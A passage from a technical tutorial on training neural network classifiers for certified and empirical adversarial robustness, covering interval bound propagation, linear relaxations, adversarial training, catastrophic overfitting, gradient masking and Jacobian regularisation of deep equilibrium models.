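$L_{\text{IBP}}$ rises with every $m_i$, so it is never smaller than the true worst-case cross-entropy. It also meets the containment test, because if $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is below $\ln 2$, then $\sum_i e^{m_i}$ is below 1, so every $m_i$ is negative and the input is robust. In the example, the loss is 0.20 without a perturbation and 0.47 at the true worst case, while $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is 0.97. The calculation uses only affine maps, absolute values and maxima, so ordinary software can compute its gradient with respect to the weights.

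### Linear relaxations

IBP records two limits for each unit and nothing about how units vary together. The loss of information is easiest to see in

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1,$$

computed by two separate units. The answer is always 0. IBP finds that each term lies between 0 and 1 and concludes that $y$ lies between $-1$ and 1, because nothing in the calculation shows that the two terms rise and fall together.

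A linear relaxation keeps some of that information by bounding each unit between two linear functions of its input. A unit needs no relaxation if it is stable, meaning that its input keeps the same sign over the whole box. If $l \ge 0$ the ReLU has no effect, and if $u \le 0$ its output is 0. For an unstable unit, with $l < 0 < u$, the ReLU has a corner inside the interval, and the relaxation must enclose it. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, set out the common choices side by side. DeepZ uses two parallel lines with slope $\lambda = u/(u-l)$:

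$$\lambda x \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \;\le\; \lambda x - \lambda l .$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval, and the lower line passes through the corner at zero. CROWN uses the same upper line but chooses the lower one based on the interval. The lower line is $0$ if $-l \ge u$, when at least half of the interval is negative, and $x$ otherwise.

For $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, DeepZ gives $0.5x \le \mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le 0.5x + 0.5$. Subtracting one such term from the other cancels the $0.5x$ parts and leaves $y$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. This range is half as wide as the one from IBP, but the exact value of $y$ is 0.

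CROWN does no better than IBP on this example. Its upper limit on $y$ is $0.5x + 0.5 - 0$, which reaches 1 at $x = 1$, because lines with different slopes do not cancel. On a single unit CROWN is usually tighter, since the region between its lines has area $\tfrac12 \min(u,-l)\,(u-l)$, which is never more than DeepZ's $-ul$. So which relaxation is tighter depends on the network as well as on the unit. Any lower line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid, and a slope of 0.5 would recover the DeepZ result here. The verifier α,β-CROWN optimises these slopes, which are the α in its name, for each problem.

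To bound a whole network, the program starts from the quantity of interest and works backwards. It replaces each unit with its upper line if the unit's coefficient is positive and with its lower line if the coefficient is negative, and repeats this for each earlier layer until only the inputs remain. This procedure is called back-substitution. In the two-input network, $h_1$ is stable and equals $x_1 + x_2$. The other unit has $l = -0.5$ and $u = 1.5$, so $\lambda = 0.75$ and $h_2 \le 0.75(x_1 - x_2) + 0.375$. Substituting both gives

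$$h_2 - h_1 - 0.5 \;\le\; -0.25\,x_1 - 1.75\,x_2 - 0.125 .$$

The right-hand side is largest at $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0$, where it equals $-0.25$. This proves the input is robust, which IBP could not do.

The difference is large on real networks as well. For an MNIST network with ordinary training, Jovanović and colleagues plotted the share of images each method could certify as the radius grew. The area under the curve was 0.73 for IBP, 3.00 for DeepZ and 3.36 for CROWN.

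Tighter bounds need more memory and time. The largest CIFAR-10 network that Gowal and colleagues trained had 230,000 hidden units. IBP stores two numbers per unit, while back-substitution to the 3,072 inputs can need two coefficients per input for every unit, or up to 1.4 billion numbers per image. Convolutions reduce this because each unit depends on only part of the image. A compromise called CROWN-IBP uses IBP for the hidden layers and back-substitutes only from the output.

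Networks trained on plain IBP have often reached higher certified accuracy than those trained on the tighter but more computationally demanding bound, for reasons related to the shape of the loss. Gowal and colleagues found that training changes the network until its IBP bound is fairly tight.

### The training recipe

Training tends to fail if $L_{\text{IBP}}$ at the full radius simply replaces the ordinary loss, because the first bounds are enormous. Suppose every unit takes 100 inputs with weights of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ at random. Ordinary deviations mostly cancel, but IBP adds up the weights' absolute values, so the radius grows tenfold. The following ReLU roughly halves it, since the interval is roughly centred on zero. Six such layers multiply the radius by about $5^6$, or 15,600. Shrinking all the weights is the quickest way to lower such a large loss, but it can leave a network that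 gives nearly the same scores for every image.

Gowal and colleagues therefore start with $\epsilon = 0$, where the box is a single image and $L_{\text{IBP}}$ equals the ordinary loss, and slowly raise $\epsilon$ to its target. They call this schedule necessary. They also train on a weighted sum,

$$L = \kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss on unperturbed images. The weight $\kappa$ starts at 1 and falls during training, and a final value of 1/2 worked well on all their datasets. Later researchers often dropped this second schedule, wrongly according to Kaulen and colleagues, who got better results when they restored it. It can also help to train at a somewhat larger radius than the one in the exact condition.

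The early versions needed hundreds of passes over the data to raise $\epsilon$. An initialisation published in 2021 shortened this by choosing starting weights that make the bounds grow at a constant rate with depth. In the example above, weights of $\pm 0.02$ instead of $\pm 0.1$ would keep the radius from growing. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes a typical current schedule. For CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$, they train for one pass at $\epsilon = 0$, raise $\epsilon$ smoothly over 80 passes, and stop after 160. At $8/255$, they raise it over 120 passes and stop after 240. They also add a small penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which suits IBP in particular because the radius rule uses $|W|$.

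The schedule can also depend on certified accuracy during training. *BernBRS* (2026), which trains networks with polynomial activations, starts $\epsilon$ at a tenth of the target radius. After each pass, it multiplies $\epsilon$ by 1.25 if certified accuracy is at least 80%, and by 0.8 otherwise. Reaching the target takes at least eleven increases, and each decrease undoes one increase. The rule uses certified accuracy on 2,000 of the test images, so accuracy on those images is no longer a fully independent check. Using separate validation images would avoid this.

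Melis and colleagues estimate that IBP training takes about twice as much computation per batch of images as ordinary training. Training on PGD attacks with $M$ steps takes $M + 1$ times as much as ordinary training, so with ten steps it takes more than five times as much as IBP. Both methods also use longer training schedules, which add to the total.

### What the bound guarantees and what it costs

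If the IBP bound at the full radius is negative for an input, that input cannot be a false pass, apart from rounding errors. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a bound of $-10^{-7}$ proves little if the accumulated rounding error could be larger. A developer can guard against this by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, or by requiring the bound to be below zero by a small margin.

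The training loss itself does not provide this guarantee. While $\epsilon$ is rising, the bound covers only the smaller set, and the weighted sum includes a clean loss that does not measure the effect of perturbations. In the two-input network with $\kappa = 1/2$, the weighted loss is 0.59, which is below $\ln 2$, although the IBP bound on the violation is still positive. The developer has to recompute the bound for each input separately, using the final weights and the full radius and leaving out the clean term. A tighter method may then certify inputs that IBP cannot, as back-substitution did in the example.

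Training for the guarantee lowers clean accuracy. Melis and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10, all for a standard seven-layer network. The IBP rows come from a 2025 benchmark. AD-CERT, their own method, adds the IBP loss to a loss on attacked images.

| Radius | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Attacks only | 88.67% | About 0% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% |
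| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Attacks only | 73.55% | About 0% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |

IBP's clean accuracy is 21 points lower than that of training on attacks at the smaller radius and 25 points lower at the larger one, but a verifier can prove robustness for more than half of the test images at $2/255$ and about a third at $8/255$. The evidence behind the zeros for attack-trained networks is thin, since Melis and colleagues tried only ten images and the verifier proved none of them robust within 1,000 seconds each. If those ten were a random sample, the true share could still be as high as 26%. A network can also be robust on images where the verifier fails. The attack-trained network for $2/255$ kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, and it may well be robust on most of those images, although proving it would take too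 much computation.

Adding attacks to the loss recovers more than half of the lost clean accuracy at $2/255$ but only about a fifth at $8/255$. Certified accuracy at $8/255$ has improved little since 2018, when Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 67.96%. That is a certified accuracy of 32.04%, less than four points below AD-CERT. SortNet, a network whose architecture limits how fast the output can change, has the best result at this radius in the comparison by Melis and colleagues, 40.39%. At $2/255$ it reaches 56.94%, much lower than AD-CERT.

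The loss of accuracy is small on simpler images. For MNIST with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, plain IBP reaches 98.54% clean and 93.80% certified accuracy. Gowal and colleagues also tried a much harder task, training a network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with the images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They could verify 6.13% of the validation images at $\epsilon = 1/255$. That is far above the 0.1% that a constant classifier would get, but far too low for most uses.

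### Making the exact check cheaper

Exact verification can take longer than training, even for a network trained for provable robustness. Melis and colleagues trained their $2/255$ network in about seven hours but needed about three days to verify it, an average of 26 seconds per test image. Verification time depends largely on how many ReLUs are unstable.

One common exact method writes the network as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. An unstable unit with input $x$ and output $y$ needs a variable $a$ that is either 0 or 1:

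$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge x, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l\,(1-a).$$

If $a = 1$, the constraints force $y = x$, and if $a = 0$, they force $y = 0$. A stable unit doesn't need $a$, because its case is already known. Each unit that becomes stable halves the number of on-off combinations a solver may have to consider, so twenty of them reduce it by a factor of about a million. Branch and bound first solves an easier problem in which $a$ can be any number from 0 to 1. The largest $y$ this allows is $u(x-l)/(u-l)$, the same upper line as in DeepZ and CROWN. Narrower limits bring this line closer to the ReLU, so the solver needs fewer splits.

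Developers can encourage both properties during training. The number of unstable units, like certified accuracy, has no useful gradient, but a penalty such as $\max(0, \min(u, -l))$ does. It measures how far the interval would have to shift for the unit to become stable, and it is zero if the unit is already stable. For $h_2$ in the example, with limits $-0.5$ and 1.5, the penalty is 0.5.

Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, tests penalties of this kind on networks that replace a computationally demanding function inside a larger optimisation problem. One penalises unstable units, another the total width of the limits over all hidden units, and a third the gap between the easier problem and the exact one at the training points. The first two use IBP limits, which add the computation of one forward pass to each training step. At best, the final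 problem was solved four orders of magnitude faster than with a network trained without penalties, and accuracy remained competitive. The task was to fit a function rather than to classify images.

The strength of the penalty has to suit the size of the box, because a network whose units are all stable is linear over the whole box. This is harmless for a classifier, since each box covers only the surroundings of one image and the network can be a different linear function around the next. In Tsay's problems the box is the entire input range, so a network with no unstable units could fit only a straight line or plane.

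A stability penalty is a proxy for robustness and does not bound the violation, since a network whose units are all stable can still misclassify every image. Gowal and colleagues note that an earlier method of this type gave no meaningful measure of verified accuracy during training, but matched the best results of its time when an exact solver checked the finished network. The penalty is best used to help a later verifier finish, alongside a loss that rewards robustness directly.

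### Intervals over the parameters

The same arithmetic works when the weights are uncertain as well as the inputs. Suppose that each weight lies within $R$ of a central value $M$, where both are matrices. The rules for an affine layer become

$$\mu' = M\mu + b, \qquad r' = |M|\,r + R\,(|\mu| + r),$$

which reduce to the earlier ones when $R = 0$. The result is a box that contains the output of every network whose weights lie in the given range.

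*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) uses such a box to decide how far a developer can safely change a trained model. IBP gives an upper bound on the loss of every model in the box, so any update that stays inside the box keeps the loss below that bound on the data checked. To guarantee accuracy as well, the paper optimises a smooth version of accuracy when searching for the box.

Parameter intervals can also bound the effect of poisoned data, training examples that an attacker has altered or inserted. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) tracks a box of parameters through training instead of a single set. The box starts as a single point, the known initial weights. At every step, the method bounds the gradients over the current box, allows for the largest change the attacker's edits could make, and computes a new box that contains every possible result of the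 update. If all models in the final box give an image the same label, no allowed poisoning could have changed that label. Like an incomplete verifier, the method may return no answer. It covers attackers who alter examples slightly and attackers who insert arbitrary ones, and it extends to cases where training data is removed or replaced.

The boxes can become very loose over many updates, for the same reason that IBP fails on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Suppose a model has one parameter $w$ and learns the average $\bar y$ of 100 numbers by repeating $w \leftarrow w - 0.1\,(w - \bar y)$. An attacker may change one of the numbers by up to 1, which shifts the average by at most 0.01, so the true uncertainty in $w$ never exceeds 0.01. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $w$ in the update as unrelated, so it multiplies the radius by 1.1 at each step and adds 0.001, while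 the correct factor is 0.9. After 50 steps the computed radius is 1.16, more than a hundred times too large.

Sosnin and colleagues reduce this looseness with mixed-integer programming, which takes more computation. The bounds are also tighter when training runs are short and few parameters are trained. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) uses the method to bound how much a model's loss could change if someone replaced training examples, and from this bounds the expected difference between the model's loss on training data and on new data. The paper's largest experiments train only a classification layer on top of a language model. In these experiments, the bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than other sound ones, but they are finite only if the computed box of parameters stays bounded throughout training.

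## Searching for the worst case, and mixing search with bounds

IBP produces networks that a verifier can prove robust, but it lowers clean accuracy considerably. The most common alternative is to search for a damaging perturbation and train on whatever the search finds. The resulting surrogate is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Many recent methods mix the two losses. This often trains better networks than IBP alone, but the mixed loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst case.

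### Training on attacks

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, write adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

For each image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the inner maximisation looks for the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. PGD approximates the inner maximum by starting from zero or from a random $\delta$ and repeating

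$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big[\delta + \beta\, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i)\big)\big],$$

where $\beta$ is the step size and $\Pi$ clips every coordinate back to between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The update uses only the sign of the gradient because, if the loss were linear, the best move would change every coordinate by the full amount in whichever direction raises the loss. After a chosen number of steps, training holds the resulting perturbation $\hat\delta$ fixed and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights.

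Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the loss at $\hat\delta$ and $L^*$ the true worst-case loss over the allowed set. Clipping keeps $\hat\delta$ inside that set, so $L_{\text{adv}} \le L^*$ even if the search misses the worst perturbation. If the search finds the worst perturbation, and no other is equally bad, then the gradient at $\hat\delta$ is the gradient of $L^*$ under mild smoothness conditions.

In the two-input network used to illustrate IBP, the violation at the unperturbed input is $-1.5$. Its gradient is 0 for $x_1$ and $-2$ for $x_2$, so one step of size 0.5 lowers $x_2$ to 0 and leaves $x_1$ unchanged. The violation there is $-0.5$. This is the true worst case, which IBP overestimates, but the search does not prove that it is the maximum.

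On a small network, one can measure how much a search misses. Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks on attacks and then computed their exact robustness at $\epsilon = 0.1$ by mixed-integer programming. One network had 97.66% accuracy under PGD and 96.7% verified accuracy, so PGD missed failures on fewer than one image in a hundred. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the exact computation was too large to run.

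### The same search over the weights

Some conditions concern changes to the weights instead of the input. Storing the weights with fewer digits changes them slightly, for example, and so does further training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss:

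$$\min_\theta \max_{\|u\|_2 \le \rho} L(\theta+u).$$

SAM approximates the inner maximum with a single step. If the loss were linear, the worst change of length $\rho$ would point along the gradient, so SAM uses

$$\hat u = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L(\theta + \hat u).$$

Each update takes two gradient calculations instead of one. SAM is designed to improve accuracy on new data, and Foret and colleagues report improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. As a surrogate for robustness to weight changes, $L(\theta+\hat u)$ is again a lower bound on the worst-case loss, since $\hat u$ is only one of the allowed changes.

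SAM's single step ignores curvature. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(w_1^2 + 100\,w_2^2)$, the weights are $(1, 0)$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The gradient is $(1, 0)$, so SAM evaluates the loss at $(1.1, 0)$ and gets 0.605, up from 0.5. The true maximum is about 1.005, and it lies almost directly along $w_2$ from the starting point. The loss curves most in that direction, but its slope there is zero at the starting point. SAM also treats $\hat u$ as a constant when it updates the weights. An exact gradient of $L(\theta + \hat u)$ would include the effect of the weights on $\hat u$, which requires second derivatives.

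### Catastrophic overfitting

Each PGD step adds to the cost of training, so developers would like to use fewer. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size $\epsilon$ from the unperturbed image, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents PGD as its multi-step version. One-step training can fail completely, as Wong and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 8/255$. They tested each network with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts:

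| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the unperturbed image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
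| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

They named the failure catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one training run in which it occurred. Around the 23rd pass over the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the average loss under the one-step attack. The one-step loss was therefore a close surrogate for the loss under a much stronger search until the collapse, when it improved while robustness disappeared.

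One gradient step finds the worst perturbation exactly if the gradient is constant throughout the allowed set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how close the gradient is to constant with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its perturbation set. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. Training had lowered the loss at the points the attack reached and left it high elsewhere. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) show the same pattern in a collapsed network, whose accuracy stays high against a one-step attack of size 6/255 but drops sharply at 2/255. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares this to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a trigger pattern instead of the image's content. This would explain why attacked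 images can become easier to classify than clean ones.

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by making the training perturbations more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD perturbation to a corner of the allowed box, which removes most of the variety. This gave 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. They argue that the random start helps mainly by shortening the average perturbation, to about the length of a plain step of 7/255. Training with that plain step and no randomness gave 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% from a random start. The random start stopped working at a radius of 10/255.

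Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty equal to one minus the gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse at every radius they tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower than with FGSM.

### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

Later remedies need less computation, but they don't all transfer to new data. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that shortly before the collapse, the attack step lowers the loss on a few training images instead of raising it. AAER, a penalty on these abnormal examples, prevented the collapse in the paper's experiments with almost no extra computation. When Teymourian and colleagues tried AAER on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.89%. A method that adds stronger random noise reached 1.90%, and their own method, SORA, reached 35.54%.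 They used a single published configuration for each older method, but they also searched for better settings and found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

SORA shortens the attack step when the gradient changes quickly along it. It compares the gradient $g$ before the step with the gradient $g'$ after it, using the ratio $r = \mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g' / \|g\|_1$, which equals 1 if the gradient has not changed. SORA keeps a running average of $r$ and sets the largest step for the next batch to $0.02/(1-r)$, capped at $2\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, the cap applies once $r$ exceeds about 0.68, while $r = 0$ gives a step of about 5/255. Each colour value then gets a random step between zero and this maximum. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the cap almost throughout, but on PathMNIST it kept adjusting the step.

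Tests on PathMNIST by Teymourian and colleagues suggest that the step length contributes more to SORA's success than the varied perturbations to which they attribute much of it. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was 45.56% with the full method, 45.35% without the random sampling, and 17.23% without the adaptive step length. This fits the explanation that Andriushchenko and Flammarion gave in 2020.

A different approach keeps the attack unchanged and corrects the weights. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved the weights of an FGSM run and their running average every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under the same attack. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones.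 The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this path, although robustness fell by 69–77%. Gradient descent on that loss therefore has almost no tendency to return to the robust weights.

Pan therefore resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than eight points below its best value so far. The reset is added to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's scores on clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. Accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45% with resets, compared with 50.49% for multi-step training with averaged weights, which takes longer. However, four runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%. The method is also sensitive to the threshold: in one run, a threshold of ten points instead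 of eight triggered the reset one pass later, and final accuracy was 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Resets do not fix plain FGSM training, because its running average eventually drifts too.

A developer who trains on one-step attacks should therefore test for the collapse during training. Wong and colleagues measure accuracy under PGD on a small batch of training images and stop when it drops. The check has to be frequent, since the collapse took only 75 batches in Pan's run. Teymourian and colleagues track the cosine between $g$ and $g'$, which takes less computation because training can obtain both with almost no extra work. In their CIFAR-10 run, the cosine began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly separated from accuracy under PGD. Accuracy under the training attack that rises above clean accuracy is another clear warning.

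### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when damaging perturbations exist but the search fails to find them because the gradients carry no useful information. Catastrophic overfitting ends in gradient masking, which can also occur with other training methods. In Pan's run, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% during the collapse, while the ten-step attack broke the network. A developer who tested with only three steps would have concluded that robustness had improved.

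Large scores are enough to cause masking. With a radius of 0.8 instead of 0.5, the two-input network is no longer robust. A single gradient step lowers $x_2$ to $-0.3$, where the violation is $+0.1$. Multiplying both output scores by 100 doesn't change any labels, so the counterexample still exists. But at the unperturbed input, the wrong class now trails by 150 instead of 1.5, and the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-150}$, or $10^{-65}$. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so PGD never leaves the unperturbed input and reports it as robust.

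Several checks can expose a failed search:

- Use more steps and more random starts. If accuracy keeps falling as the search gets longer, the shorter search was too weak.
- Attack the difference between the scores instead of the cross-entropy. In the example, this restores the gradient and finds the counterexample in one step.
- Run an attack that needs no gradients, as Uesato and colleagues did. If it finds failures that PGD missed, the gradients are misleading.
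- Increase the radius. A larger set can only make the worst case worse, so accuracy under attack should never rise. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same grey, so no classifier can truly exceed 10% on the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10. A higher score means that the attack is failing.

Pan ran the full AutoAttack suite, which includes a gradient-free attack, on the finished networks. The additional attacks changed accuracy by at most 0.02 points, which is good evidence against masking. This test is necessary even when training seemed to go well, because one of Pan's collapsed runs kept a high validation score under ten-step PGD but lost its robustness on the test images.

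### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

Since attack-trained networks are hard to verify and IBP-trained ones are less accurate, researchers have looked for losses in between. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, study losses that a single parameter can move from one to the other. Writing $L_{\text{ver}}$ for the IBP loss, the starting point is

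$$L_{\text{adv}} \le L^* \le L_{\text{ver}}.$$

SABR, a method from 2023, mixes the two by shrinking the box. It first runs PGD to find a point $x_{\text{adv}}$. It then applies IBP to a small box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ near that point, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. To keep this box within the allowed set, SABR moves its centre inwards if necessary:

$$x_\lambda = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_{\text{adv}},\ \{x' : \|x'-x\|_\infty \le (1-\lambda)\epsilon\}\big).$$

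Here Proj gives the nearest point in the set. The loss is $L_{\text{adv}}$ when $\lambda = 0$ and $L_{\text{ver}}$ when $\lambda = 1$.

In the two-input network at radius 0.5, the attack finds the point $(1, 0)$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the small box has radius 0.1, so its centre moves to $(1, 0.1)$. Over this box, $h_1$ is at least 0.9 and $h_2$ is at most 1.1, which bounds the violation by $1.1 - 0.9 - 0.5 = -0.3$. This is much closer to the true worst case of $-0.5$ than the full IBP bound of 0.5, but it is above the true value only because the small box happens to contain the worst point. For the narrow peak at $d = 0.7$, a gradient search from $d = 0$ does not move, so SABR with $\lambda = 0.1$ covers only values of $d$ between $-0.1$ and 0.1 and returns $-1$, although the true maximum is 2.

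MTL-IBP, one of the methods that De Palma and colleagues introduce, simply takes a weighted sum. The name refers to multi-task learning, since the network trains on two objectives at once:

$$L_{\text{MTL}} = a\,L_{\text{ver}} + (1-a)\,L_{\text{adv}}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1.$$

For an image with $L_{\text{adv}} = 0.4$ and $L_{\text{ver}} = 2.4$, a weight of $a = 0.1$ on the IBP loss $L_{\text{ver}}$ gives a combined loss of $0.24 + 0.36 = 0.6$. The IBP term supplies 40% of this total despite its 10% weight, because IBP losses are usually much larger than adversarial losses.

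De Palma and colleagues also mix the score differences (CC-IBP) and the logarithms of the losses (Exp-IBP). With two classes, these two methods give 0.51 and 0.48 for the same image. After careful tuning, all of these methods perform similarly on the larger image datasets, which suggests that being able to adjust the balance matters more than the formula.

The best balance between search and bounds depends on the verifier used after training. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, the best values of $a$ lie between 0.001 and 0.01 at a radius of $2/255$, but around 0.5 at $8/255$. De Palma and colleagues explain that branch and bound is less effective for larger perturbations, so training has to make the network easier to verify.

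They also get good results with an attack that takes little compute. It uses one step from a random start, large enough to reach the boundary of the perturbation set, except at $2/255$ on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues found that such large steps caused catastrophic overfitting when they trained on attacks alone. The IBP term probably helps prevent this, because $L_{\text{ver}}$ rises if the loss becomes high anywhere in the perturbation set.

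### Why the guarantee has to come from a verifier

A mixture of a lower and an upper bound is neither. In the numerical example, the true worst-case loss could be anywhere from 0.4 to 2.4. If it is 0.5, the mixture of 0.6 is too high, and if it is 1.4, the mixture is too low. Since 0.6 is below $\ln 2$, a developer who treated it as a bound would accept the image as robust, although with two classes a worst-case loss of 1.4 means that some allowed perturbation changes the label. The mixture is an upper bound only if

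$$a \ge \frac{L^* - L_{\text{adv}}}{L_{\text{ver}} - L_{\text{adv}}},$$

which requires $a \ge 0.05$ in the first case and $a \ge 0.5$ in the second. The threshold differs from image to image, and computing it requires the unknown $L^*$. In the terms used here, both SABR and MTL-IBP are proxies.

Melis and colleagues call the leading methods of this kind unsound, including their own. AD-CERT adds a term to the IBP loss that is not even a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The term measures how much the network's predictions on an attacked image differ from those of an attack-trained "teacher" network on the clean image. Suppose the teacher gives the correct one of two classes a probability of only 40%, and the new network gives it 99% even under attack. The ordinary loss under attack is 0.01, but this term is 2.09, so it can be far above the worst-case loss.

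Practitioners accept this because the training loss only needs to produce an accurate network that the verifier can handle. After training, De Palma and colleagues run branch and bound on each test image at the full radius. This proof depends only on the finished weights, so the training loss can't cause a false certificate by wrongly treating an image as robust. For CIFAR-10 at $2/255$, MTL-IBP reached 80.11% clean and 63.24% certified accuracy, compared with 68.06% and 56.18% for plain IBP, although De Palma and colleagues chose $a$ using the test images.

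With this approach, the choice of $a$ depends partly on how much computation is available for verification. IBP alone generally proves fewer images robust as $a$ falls, which leaves more work for branch and bound. On ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma and colleagues tried branch and bound only on networks trained with $a$ of at least 0.05, because of the computation it requires. They suspect that smaller values might have given better results. If no verifier can handle the model, the main reason for adding the IBP term no longer applies.

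## Penalising the Jacobian to keep fixed points stable

Since developers can't afford to compute a Jacobian's spectral radius at every training step, they usually stabilise fixed points by penalising the Jacobian's overall size instead. The main use of this penalty is in deep equilibrium models, neural networks whose output is itself a fixed point. An ordinary network passes its input $x$ through a stack of different layers. A deep equilibrium model has a single layer $f_\theta$ and returns a state $z^*$ that this layer leaves unchanged:

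$$z^* = f_\theta(z^*; x).$$

If applying the layer repeatedly converges, the limit is a fixed point $z^*$, so the model behaves like a network of infinite depth. In practice, a numerical solver finds $z^*$. Training only has to store $z^*$, so it uses much less memory than training a deep stack of layers.

In general, the layer is not guaranteed to have a fixed point, or to have only one (*Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks*, 2021). Fixed points also become harder to find as the model's predictions improve during training, as Bai, Koltun and Kolter (2021) describe in *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization*. By the end of training, the solver can need more than three times as many steps to reach the same precision. Developers therefore cap the number of steps, so training uses states that are not quite fixed points, which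 makes the gradients noisy.

### How the spectral radius affects the solver and the gradient

Suppose the solver simply applies the layer repeatedly, starting near $z^*$. If $J$ is the Jacobian of $f_\theta$ with respect to $z$ at the fixed point, a small deviation $e_t = z_t - z^*$ follows

$$e_{t+1} \approx J e_t, \qquad e_t \approx J^t e_0 .$$

In the long run, each step multiplies the size of the deviation by about $\rho(J)$. Reducing it to a thousandth of its size takes about 10 steps if $\rho = 0.5$, 66 if $\rho = 0.9$ and 688 if $\rho = 0.99$. If $\rho$ is above 1, almost every deviation eventually grows.

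The gradient depends on the same matrix. For a loss $\ell$,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z^*}\,(I-J)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(z^*;x)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Inverting $I - J$ would take too long, so software finds the product of the first two factors by repeating $u^\top \leftarrow u^\top J + \partial \ell/\partial z^*$. This update is linear, so it converges from every starting point exactly when $\rho(J) < 1$.

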